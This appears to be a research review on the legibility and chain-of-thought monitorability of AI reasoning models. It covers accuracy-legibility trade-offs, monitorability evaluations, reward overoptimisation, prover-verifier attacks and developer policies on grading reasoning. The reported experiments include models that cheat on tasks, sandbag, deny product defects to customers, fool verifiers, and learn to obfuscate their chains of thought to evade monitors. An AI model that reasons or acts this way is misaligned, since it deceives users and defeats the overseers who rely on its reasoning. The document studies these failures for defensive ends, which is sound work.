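In their main table, Lu and colleagues average the points on a frontier. If a method finds another useful model that is legible but less accurate, the method's average accuracy falls, even though the developer has gained an option and lost none. Hypervolume is better in this respect because an extra model can't lower it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a better average doesn't guarantee a better frontier, and they plot the full frontiers in an appendix.

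Lu and colleagues also use hypervolume during training. After each step, they multiply the reward by 0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(h), where h is the area or volume that the latest version of the model adds to the frontier. A version that adds nothing gets half the usual reward, and one that adds a lot gets up to double the usual reward. In one comparison this improved all three measures, with accuracy rising from 83.2% to 85.0%, but in other comparisons some measures improved and others got worse. The multiplier applies to accuracy and clarity alike, so it doesn't change their relative weights. A second method in the same paper does change the weights during training.

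No summary number can replace knowing what the user needs. The software review gives an example about choosing tests for a program, where the aims are to run as much of the code as possible at low cost. One set of solutions scored better on eight common indicators, including hypervolume, but its only full-coverage option cost 500. A user who insists on full coverage would want the other set, which offered it for 450. The higher-scoring set also included a solution with zero cost and zero coverage, and the review recommends removing such solutions before calculating anything. The equivalent here is a model that answers "yes" to everything, which is perfectly predictable but should not be included in any frontier.

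### Baselines

Four cheaper alternatives to a transparency penalty belong on the same plot.

The easiest baseline to include is a prompt that asks for clarity. Such a prompt gave Hase and Potts's larger model about a third of the improvement that training did, so leaving out this baseline would have overstated the effect of training.

Researchers can also stop correctness-only training early. If they plot the accuracy and legibility of every saved version as a curve, they can check whether any version matches the legible model on both measures, without choosing a stopping point in advance. Jiao and colleagues compared their tandem-trained model with one early-stopped version.

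Researchers most often leave out the comparison with a smaller or different model of equal accuracy. If a legibility-trained model scores 60%, and an ordinary model scores the same and is just as easy for readers to follow, a developer could use the ordinary model and skip the legibility training. Models of similar accuracy can differ widely in how easy they are to follow. Among the 12 models that Roytburg and colleagues tested, Kimi-K2-Thinking and a compact model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had accuracies of 70% and 68%, but they ranked first and tenth for how well weaker models could continue their reasoning.

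The final baseline is a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the penalty, which shows how much of the accuracy loss the penalty caused. For tandem training, a control like this showed that most of the initial loss came from the algorithm. All four baselines should get a similar amount of training and be allowed the same amount of reasoning, or the plot will also reflect those differences.

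### Paying in something other than accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues cite Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) for the idea of a legibility tax. Leike separates three drawbacks of making a model behave as people want. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a model is ready for use.

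Some legibility methods look better when judged on accuracy alone than when the extra time or text they require is also counted. Jiao and colleagues' tandem training barely reduced performance but took about 20% longer. Kim and Lee's translator also loses almost no accuracy, but writing every solution twice could double the amount of text.

Leike also proposes measuring the performance tax as the extra compute needed to recover the lost performance, which converts directly into money. If a model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the baseline model, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the three additional attempts gives 30%.

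The conversion works only if there is a way to pick out the better answer, and the result may depend on how many attempts the user can make. Lee and colleagues' reward for transferable reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on single attempts but raised it when they took the most common of 64 answers. A report should therefore give accuracy at more than one number of attempts.

The acceptable tax also depends on the use. Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch. A much higher tax could be acceptable for AI safety research, because that work may be a small part of the total cost. If it costs 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%.

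### A smaller model that thinks for longer

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is the best example of legibility requiring more computing. It introduced three kinds of evaluation, 13 in total, covering 24 test environments. In the first kind, the researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and a monitor has to detect from the model's reasoning that the change affected the model's behaviour. In the second, experts list the few ways a problem can be solved, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In the third, the monitor has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

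The researchers trained a family of models that differed by up to a hundredfold in pretraining compute and gave each the same reinforcement learning. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, then plotted monitorability against average success on science, mathematics and coding problems. This produces a trade-off curve by varying model size and reasoning effort instead of a penalty weight. The plot also shows which points are dominated at each level of ability.

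A developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The two are about equally capable, and the smaller one is easier to monitor but uses more computing. If the developer instead uses that extra computing to let the large model reason for longer, the smaller model is slightly less capable than the large one but much easier to monitor. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" to mean the extra computing in one passage and the lost capability in another. Both uses are reasonable, but a reader who sees only the phrase can't tell which is meant.

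The researchers trained each model only once, so the medium-sized model's noticeable difference from the others could be chance. The points on the plot are interpolated between measured levels of effort. The ability tests resemble the training tasks, so the smaller models might fall further behind on unfamiliar ones. The comparison also leaves out how long a user has to wait.

Developers can also use extra computing after the model has answered. When the researchers asked models a follow-up question, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, the new reasoning helped the monitor, especially if the model had originally thought only briefly. The follow-up answer alone helped less than the reasoning behind it. A developer could limit follow-up questions to cases that look suspicious.

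### When noise looks like a loss of legibility

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a correction to the scoring of tests that add a hint or make some other change.

For each problem, the researchers sample the model 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. The hint's effect is the difference in how often the behaviour occurs with and without it. A monitor can detect the hint's influence only if the hint affects the model, so the original method kept only problems where the measured effect was above zero.

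Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time with or without the hint. By chance, it might give that answer 4 times in 30 without the hint and 8 times in 30 with it, which looks like an effect of 13 points. If the monitor finds no sign of the hint in those eight chains of thought, it is penalized for missing an effect that didn't exist. When hints have no effect, about half the estimates are still above zero.

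Requiring the effect to exceed 1.96 standard errors would exclude this example. But if the researchers reuse the same samples to calculate the score, the problems that qualify will be those where luck exaggerated the effect. Guan and colleagues therefore use 18 of each 30 samples to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 12 to score it. Luck in the first group then can't inflate the score, though each score is based on fewer samples.

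They also leave a result blank if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify. For the other kinds of test, they require at least three positive cases. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* instead keeps cases where the change altered the model's output at least 5% of the time, so scores from the two sources aren't directly comparable.

The correction overturned one of OpenAI's own results. On a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, monitorability had seemed to drop late in a large training run. Under the new rule, too few problems qualified after about step 600 to report a score. The researchers read the samples and found that many of the wrong answers late in training were not the ones the hint had suggested. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and its ordinary mistakes were lowering the monitor's score.

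The same thing could easily happen with a transparency penalty. If training makes a model less likely to follow hints, fewer cases remain to test the monitor on, so the score gets noisier as the behaviour improves. Missing scores should be left blank on the plot, because plotting them as zeros would make an improvement look like a failure.

### Choosing the legibility axis

Researchers largely agree on how to measure accuracy, but not legibility. Several measurement choices can raise or lower a model's legibility score without changing how easy the model is to follow.

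A reader who accepts every solution in an unfiltered sample without reading any will be right 80% of the time if the model is 80% accurate and 60% of the time if it is 60% accurate. The more accurate model will therefore look more legible. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem when testing their verifiers. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions to each problem, gave the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong ones, and recorded how often the solution it rated highest was right. With this method, guessing would score 50% whatever the model's accuracy.

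Balancing a sample between correct and incorrect solutions can make an accurate model look less legible than it is, because its mistakes are mainly on hard problems. Suppose readers judge 90% of solutions to easy problems correctly and 60% of solutions to hard ones, whichever of two models wrote them. If hard problems make up half of the first model's balanced sample and three-quarters of the second's, readers score 75% on the first and 67.5% on the second. The second model appears 7.5 points less legible, although the two are equally legible on problems of the same difficulty. Reporting results separately for easy and hard problems would show this. Kirchner and colleagues split their human results into four bands by each model's own accuracy, so the same band may contain different problems for different models. Grouping problems by a third model's success rate would give every model the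 same bands.

The plot should measure legibility with a different predictor from the one that gave the reward, since the trained model may have learned that predictor's particular weaknesses. The choice of predictor may matter less for models that were not trained against one. Roytburg and colleagues' two main weak models ranked the 12 reasoning models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, and a somewhat stronger third model agreed with both. But this agreement is little evidence about a model trained for thousands of steps against a single predictor.

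Guan and colleagues also point out that a monitor can score low either because the reasoning lacks the relevant information or because the monitor doesn't understand it. Running a much stronger monitor on the same text would help distinguish the two, since if it succeeds where the weaker one fails, the information was there. Guan and colleagues add that some omissions are harmless, such as leaving 2 × 2 = 4 out of a long multiplication when the monitor already knows the answer.

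Averages can hide the cases that matter most. OpenAI's models were fairly monitorable overall, but their monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether models are telling users what they want to hear. The choice of test can also reverse a finding. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared monitorability with how well models can control their reasoning when asked, for example by avoiding a particular word. On a set of physics questions, models that were better at avoiding a word tended to be less monitorable, with a correlation of −0.55. On Scruples, models that were better at any kind of control tended to be more monitorable. The paper warns that noise affects these rankings, and it reports the uncertainty for each test.

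If someone might try to fool the predictor, the worst case matters more than any average. Nobody can test every attack, so it is more honest to report how much training an attacker needed than to claim that a verifier is robust. Kirchner and colleagues measured this by training new provers only to deceive, using three different rewards, and counting the steps until each succeeded. After the first round of training, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth the size of the prover. Against a verifier a thousandth the size, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4.

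### A checklist, applied to one paper

Kim and Lee's translator is a good test of these recommendations, because its headline result is that the tax disappears.

| What to report | What Kim and Lee report |
|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, after correctness-only training and for the legible system | 9.6%, 57.0% and 56.9% |
| The predictor's own accuracy | Nothing |
| Test size, intervals and repeated runs | 1,024 problems, with no intervals or repeats |
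| Several penalty settings | One setting, though eight rounds of training gave eight versions to plot |
| The same training without the legibility reward | The solver alone |
| A prompt for clarity | A sample from the untrained translator, with no score |
| An early-stopped model and a smaller one | Neither |
| Extra computing | Length limits, but not typical lengths |
| Legibility to a held-out predictor, balanced and by difficulty | Nothing |
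| Resistance to attack | The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first |
| Human readers | None, as they acknowledge |

The accuracy items on the list are reasonably well covered, but the legibility items are almost entirely missing, so the system can be placed on the plot's accuracy axis but not on its legibility axis. Kim and Lee also tried a smaller verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, and saw little improvement in legibility, but they judged this, too, by reading samples.

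Filling the gap would take no further training. A small model not used in the game could judge three versions of each answer: the solver's own solution, the untrained translator's and the final translator's. The solver got about 440 test problems wrong. Judging those and an equal number of right answers would be enough to estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, how often the judge rejects a wrong answer.

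## Do legibility gains survive continued optimisation?

A plot of accuracy against legibility shows models only at the time of testing. Developers usually keep training them, and each further step is another chance for a model to satisfy the predictor without becoming easier to follow. Some early gains in legibility have lasted only a few hundred steps.

### Why a high score can stop meaning anything

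In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a language model is increasingly optimised against a reward model, which is trained to imitate human preferences. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and then scored its answers with the large one. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

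Chance explains part of the gap. Suppose a predictor's score is an answer's true quality plus random error, and quality and error vary equally. If training picks out answers that score 4 points above average, they will be only about 2 points better, because half of their lead comes from random error. But random error would only slow the improvement, so the fall must have another cause. One possibility is that a predictor makes its worst mistakes on unusual answers, and training moves the model towards them.

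Gao and colleagues measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. In one method, the model wrote many answers to each question and they kept the one with the highest score. The true gain then followed

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best stopping point wastes all of it. With reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d, and the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the best distance. They chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

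Reward models with more parameters or more data gave better results. A larger language model didn't exploit its reward model noticeably more, since the true score peaked at almost the same distance with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. That is reassuring, but we can't conclude much about today's far larger models from two sizes.

Continued optimisation can put pressure on legibility in three ways. A predictor may judge the model's output, as the verifier does in a prover-verifier game, or it may judge the chain of thought. The reward may also contain no legibility term, in which case training for right answers may change the reasoning as a side effect. A chain of thought can stop being useful by turning into gibberish, which Roger rewarded and Jose found in reasoning models. It can also stay readable but leave out what the reader needs to know.

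### Attacks on a trained verifier

In the prover-verifier game, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. That could mean the verifier was improving, but sharing weights with the helpful prover might also have slowed the sneaky prover down. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers only to deceive, and shared weights could not have slowed those.

Two of the three attacks used the game's signed relative and correctness-gated rewards, with the prover always in the sneaky role. These attacks counted as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third attack used only the verifier's score as its reward and counted as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

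All three attacks took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. The signed relative and score-only attacks kept fooling the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4, even though that verifier had faced the signed relative reward in training.

The tests are good evidence that deceiving the verifier became harder, although an attacker could train for longer than the 8,000-step limit or use a method other than reinforcement learning.

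Kirchner and colleagues also used the score-only reward as a separate training method. The prover had no assigned role and trained in each round until its accuracy dropped below 20%. The researchers then took solutions from throughout the round, half right and half wrong, and added them to the verifier's training data for the next round.

In later rounds, accuracy generally took longer to collapse. Verifiers with about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's compute benefited most, while smaller ones and one as large as the prover benefited less. But when the researchers attacked two of these verifiers with the other two rewards, resistance improved in only some cases, so practice against one kind of deception does not reliably protect against another. The pilot study found no clear evidence that such practice helped people.

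### Reward on the chain of thought

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising a model for bad intentions in its chain of thought can hide the intentions without stopping the misbehaviour.

Suppose a model can earn a reward of 1 by cheating on a problem, or 0.3 on average by solving it honestly. A monitor reads the chain of thought and subtracts 0.9 if the model mentions cheating. Open cheating now earns 0.1, which is less than honest work, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1 because the task reward depends on the answer. Raising the penalty doesn't change this, since it applies only when the chain of thought mentions cheating.

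*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict: When Can We Safely Optimize Chain-of-Thought?* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a reward on reasoning can relate to a reward on outputs, and finds that chains of thought can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict. The cheating example is a conflict because the model loses reward for describing the behaviour that earns the most task reward.

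Other rewards look safer by the same reasoning. DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language is close to orthogonal to the task reward, since a model can express almost any plan in English. Lee and colleagues' reward for reasoning that a weaker model can finish is close to aligned with the task reward, because mostly the same solutions earn both. Developers can make this comparison before training starts, but only if they know what the task reward favours. Companies have sometimes graded chains of thought by accident, and nobody would have made the comparison in those cases.

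*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) followed a conflict of this kind through training. The study gave models with 7 billion parameters three tasks with loopholes. In coding, the reward depended on two tests that the model could see, while a third stayed hidden. In mathematics, any negative number counted as correct. The third task was to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward required only that the translation compile, so a statement with no content would pass.

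Another 7-billion-parameter model monitored the trained model's chain of thought, and the trained model earned extra reward when the monitor detected no cheating. In the coding task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 steps, so stopping there would have made the training look successful. The model then learned to fool the monitor, and the cheating returned. On all three tasks, the monitor ended up less accurate than when the model was trained for task reward alone.

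The researchers made cheating easy for the models to find by fine-tuning the coding model on a few examples of it beforehand and putting hints about the loophole in the mathematics prompt. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often a model would discover a loophole, but good evidence of what happens after it does.

Automatic ratings would not have revealed the problem. Using Emmons and colleagues' scales, which run from 0 to 4, a language model rated the final versions between 3.95 and 4.00 for legibility, whichever reward they had trained on. Ratings for coverage, or how complete the reasoning looked, rose when the researchers added the monitor's reward (from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics), even though the monitor had become less accurate at predicting what the model would do.

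### Reward on the answer alone

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't fully protect it from obfuscation. Drori, Marks and colleagues point out in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that the same model writes both the reasoning and the rewarded output, so if training teaches it to avoid certain statements in its answers, it may avoid them in its reasoning too. Reinforcement learning also strengthens the reasoning that came before a rewarded answer. Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) found that obfuscation learned this way can carry over to tasks that weren't in the training.

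Anwar and colleagues saw a related effect in the mathematics and Lean tasks, where the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when they trained the model for task reward alone. The model wrote reasoning that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied flawed rewards more systematically by training models in pairs. Both models in a pair saw the same prompts, but one model's reward matched the instructions and the other's contradicted them. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, and the flawed reward went only to responses that exceeded it. In another, the model scored two replies that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward went to scores that favored Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the flawed reward went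 only to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

Three models with 20 to 120 billion parameters were trained for 120 to 800 steps, depending on the task. The models trained with flawed rewards broke the instructions 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the instructions and the chain of thought flagged only 18% of these violations.

In the length task, some answers were three times the limit even though the model had reasoned about how to stay within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one raised the monitorability scores by only about 0.1. It didn't raise them at all in the comparison of replies, where the model rarely mentioned in its reasoning which company's model had written each reply.

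These rewards are unusually perverse, since a real flaw seldom rewards a model for doing the opposite of what the prompt asks. Yan and Hewitt partly addressed this by removing the word limit that the reward contradicted from the prompt. Monitorability fell for two of the models and rose for the third, so the contradiction doesn't cause the problem. "Degrades" in the title is a little strong, because monitorability stayed low while the violations spread. The models seem to have learned the behaviour without ever learning to mention it.

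### Describing the reward to the model

Yan and Hewitt noticed that the models mostly reasoned about what was in the prompt. Their remedy is to put a description of the reward there, which they produce without knowing what is wrong with it:

1. During an ordinary training run, they save the model's answers to 50 questions every ten steps, along with the rewards.
2. A language model reads answers to the five questions whose rewards varied most, and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
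3. They add each description to the untrained model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. They train again from the original model. Half of the sampled responses come from prompts that include the description, but the model learns to write them without it.

The descriptions were often blunt; one said that the reward favoured the Gemini response regardless of quality. After training on them, the monitor flagged 85% of violations instead of 18%.

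Yan and Hewitt report two versions of the squared g-mean. The first, which measures whether the reasoning reveals a violation in the answer that follows, rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The second, which measures whether the reasoning reveals which reward the model trained on, rose from 0.17 to 0.59. Random flagging can reach 0.25 on the second measure, so on average the monitor did worse with the original reasoning than it could have by flagging at random.

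The models still broke the instructions 79% of the time. This doesn't count against the method, which aims to expose a flawed reward so that someone can fix it. False alarms are a more practical problem. When the reward for comparing replies was correct, the inferred description included an instruction to aim for an exact tie "regardless of response quality". Reasoning of that kind sounds suspicious, and the monitor often flagged models that were behaving correctly.

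### When ordinary training helps

Other evidence suggests that training for correct answers can make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, for 800 steps on different kinds of data, rewarding only correctness and format. The table shows the gains in squared g-mean, averaged over both models and over tests in science, coding and general knowledge.

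| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. Luck probably inflates the first column somewhat, because it uses the best result from the first 300 steps. The averages also hide some losses. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science alone made it much harder to monitor on coding questions and on tests of sandbagging.

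Instruction-following data, which requires a model to satisfy strict constraints, helped most consistently. The smaller model peaked at 0.57 when trained on all the other data for 600 steps and then on instruction following for another 600, compared with 0.50 when all the data were mixed together. The comparison slightly favours the two-stage version, which trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800. Training the smaller model only on instruction following substantially reduced its task performance.

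Problem difficulty also affected monitorability. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Allowing longer responses during training improved its performance slightly but lowered monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Developers who want strong reasoning tend to use hard problems and long responses, so their models may gain less monitorability.

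The monitor looks for different things in the two papers, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Yan and Hewitt's. Most tests in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* put a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning reveals its influence. As monitorability rose, the model attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, but attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to fall.

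A model that attends more closely to its prompt will probably mention hints more often. This doesn't help when the model is influenced by a past reward that nothing in the prompt refers to. Ordinary training could therefore make a model better at reporting hints while also teaching it habits that never appear in its reasoning. Even for hints, the improvement may be limited to some kinds of hint. Hase and Potts found that their training failed on cues that count against an answer.

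### Retraining the predictor, or using several

If a model learns to exploit a predictor's mistakes, an obvious response is to retrain the predictor on those mistakes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they collected new labels for the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model, and then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels came from a larger reward model instead of humans.

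In the first round, the true score collapsed below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance. But improvement slowed after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained whatever the researchers tried.

The best results came from keeping the labels from every earlier round and restarting the language model from its original weights each time. Models that continued from an over-optimised version were hard to fix, even with a better reward model. Kirchner and colleagues also restart both models and reuse old solutions in their game, which may be part of why it worked. However, restarting discards whatever else the model has learned. Wolf and colleagues' language model had only 410 million parameters, so retraining it took little compute.

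Training could also use several predictors at once, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes for reward models. An answer that exploits a flaw in one predictor may not score well with the others. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores did not clearly improve on using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters each, using either the average or the lowest score worked much better, and came close to the results of keeping all the labels.

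Using several predictors presumably helps only if they make different mistakes. The eight jurors in Self-CTRL were copies of one model, which may be why they all approved the same irrelevant rule.

### Separating the reasoning from the answer

If obfuscation spreads because one set of weights produces both the reasoning and the answer, separating the two should help. Kim and Lee do this with a translator, so the legibility reward doesn't train the solver. But the solver still trains on a task reward, and a flawed task reward could affect its reasoning, as it did in Yan and Hewitt's experiments.

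Anwar and colleagues keep one set of weights and try to tie the reasoning more closely to the answer. The model writes several chains of thought and answers for each question, and earns an extra reward:

reward = log P(answer after its own reasoning) − log(average P(answer) over all the sampled reasoning)

Suppose there are four chains, and an answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% after each of the others. The average is 35%, so the reward, before it is divided by the answer's length, is log(0.80/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain wouldn't help anyone predict the answer. The calculation doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn from the reward what would fool one.

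In their experiments with loopholes, Anwar and colleagues added this reward to the task and monitor rewards. The monitor's accuracy stayed high. The model eventually stopped cheating in coding and never cheated in mathematics. In the Lean task, it cheated less but didn't stop.

A model could game the reward by stating its answer in the reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on science questions, with prompts that told it how the reward worked. One prompt said only that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. With this prompt, 55% of reasoning chains contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% without the prompt, and the measured link between reasoning and answer was about a quarter stronger. They consider gaming rare because another model labelled only about 1% of chains as deliberate attempts. The repeated answers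 suggest that gaming was more common than that, even if the model never wrote down its motive.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, later used a similar reward to repair models whose reasoning had already become hard to monitor. They separated the training signals, so that the reward for informative reasoning trains only how the model writes its reasoning, and a penalty for drift trains only how it writes its answer. The penalty discourages the model from giving old phrases a new private meaning. The separation is incomplete because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

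One test started with a 7-billion-parameter model that cheated on coding problems and hid it. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of solutions that involved cheating fell from 86% to 27%. In another test, GPT-OSS-120B had learned to deny product defects to customers and to conceal its reasons. After 700 steps, it denied the defect in 25% of cases where there was one, down from 56%, and the monitor caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%.

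Repair was less complete when the damage came from training GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly. On science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score. These results are encouraging, especially since Wolf and colleagues found over-optimised models so hard to repair. But they come from the method as a whole, so the separate training signals may account for only part of the improvement.

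### Stopping earlier

Developers can also limit how far they train. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this limit should depend on the amount of preference data behind the reward model. In their analysis, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is how far the model may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further training can't bring any more real improvement and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

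Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million only doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8. The model can then safely move about twice as far, but the best gain is only about 1.4 times as large. The formula fitted the results closely in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues ran these experiments by selecting or reweighting a model's sampled answers, so the formula may fit less well for long runs of reinforcement learning.

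The usual way to limit drift is to penalise it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and at any given distance from the starting model the true score was the same with or without it. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty makes a model stop drifting sooner but doesn't make the predictor harder to exploit.

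Neither paper studied legibility, so their formulas don't give a safe number of steps. A developer would have to find the turning point by testing saved versions of the model with a held-out predictor or with people. The score of the predictor used for the reward doesn't show the turning point, because it keeps rising past that point.

### How long the gains have lasted

The table lists the longest relevant tests. Steps aren't strictly comparable between papers, because the amount of data in each step differs.

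| Gain | Model | Length of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's resistance to deception (Kirchner and colleagues) | GPT-4 family | 8,000 steps per attack | Held for a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size |
| Monitorability with an added reward for informative reasoning (Anwar and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | 1,000 to 2,000 steps | Held in coding and mathematics, less well in Lean |
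| Monitorability from ordinary training (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*) | 1.5 and 4 billion | 800 steps | Mostly levelled off after step 300 |
| Monitorability from describing the reward (Yan and Hewitt) | 20 to 120 billion | 120 to 800 steps | Present at the end of training |
| Repaired monitorability after concealment (*Monitorability Is Trainable*) | 120 billion | 700 steps | Present at the end of training |

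The longest test measured how well the verifier catches wrong solutions. It doesn't establish whether the helpful prover would stay legible if it trained for another 8,000 steps. For chains of thought, the longest that protection has lasted against active pressure from a monitor is 2,000 steps, in a model with 7 billion parameters. The larger models trained for less time and without a monitor's verdict in their reward.

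Developers commonly train a model in several stages, so a model that becomes legible in an early stage will later be trained with different rewards. The two-stage run in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* is the closest test of whether legibility survives this, but its second stage used the data that was best for monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves the effect of later training to future work. A direct test would take one of the repaired models, train it for several thousand more steps with rewards only for correct answers, and measure its legibility every few hundred steps using a predictor that was never used to reward it.

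## Do AI developers reward legible reasoning in practice?

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly try not to reward legible reasoning. They want to read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and a model rewarded for its reasoning might learn to write whatever the grader likes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* repeated a commitment not to put optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning of its leading models. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the documentation of Claude Opus 4.5 saying it had continued its practice of "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". Both companies have since disclosed that they graded reasoning by accident. DeepSeek's model is an exception among major models because it was rewarded for reasoning in one language.

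### The case for leaving reasoning ungraded

The argument for the policy runs as follows:

1. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gains nothing by making its reasoning pleasant to read.
2. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, the model gains by writing what the grader likes.
3. A monitor looking for bad intentions needs reasoning that the model didn't write to please it.
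4. So a developer who wants to monitor a model's reasoning shouldn't grade it.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, support the first premise by comparing the chain of thought to the numbers inside the network. Training grades neither directly, so the reasoning can contain things that training would penalise in the answer. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tasks.

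The second premise rests on experiments in which models rewarded for satisfying a monitor learned to cheat without mentioning it. For the third, good evidence suggests that ungraded reasoning is useful. Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o look for cheating on coding tasks during the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

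The argument also depends on the model writing down the relevant thoughts. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why it might. The first is that some reasoning requires it. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each word through a fixed stack of layers. A result from near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a word and then reads it, so a long calculation in which every step depends on the last has to pass through the text. The second reason is that models often reason aloud even when they don't have to.

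A model's habit of writing out its reasoning is much less dependable than its need to. A model probably needs written reasoning to plan a complicated data theft, but it may not need any to give a deliberately wrong answer to an easy question. Korbak and colleagues warn that even when a model has to write something, the text could look harmless while the incriminating reasoning happens elsewhere.

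### Objections to the policy

Reasoning can drift away from readable language even if nobody grades it. In older training methods, people had written or rated nearly everything the model learned from. Reinforcement learning on right answers doesn't tie reasoning to human language in this way, and Emmons and colleagues add that a new kind of network might reason in numbers instead of words. Korbak and colleagues say developers should measure monitorability throughout training, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if the score falls. Going back is sensible, but the developer would lose whatever abilities the model had gained since, so there can be a legibility tax even when reasoning is left ungraded.

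Rewards on the answer also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues describe two less obvious routes. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and let it influence their ratings, which a reward model then learns to imitate. And if a developer uses a monitor to find loopholes in its training tasks and closes them, the remaining loopholes will tend to be ones that models exploit without mentioning it in their reasoning. Defenders of the policy can reply that grading the reasoning directly would add to these pressures without removing any. This is a good reply, but in making it they concede that the first premise is only approximately true.

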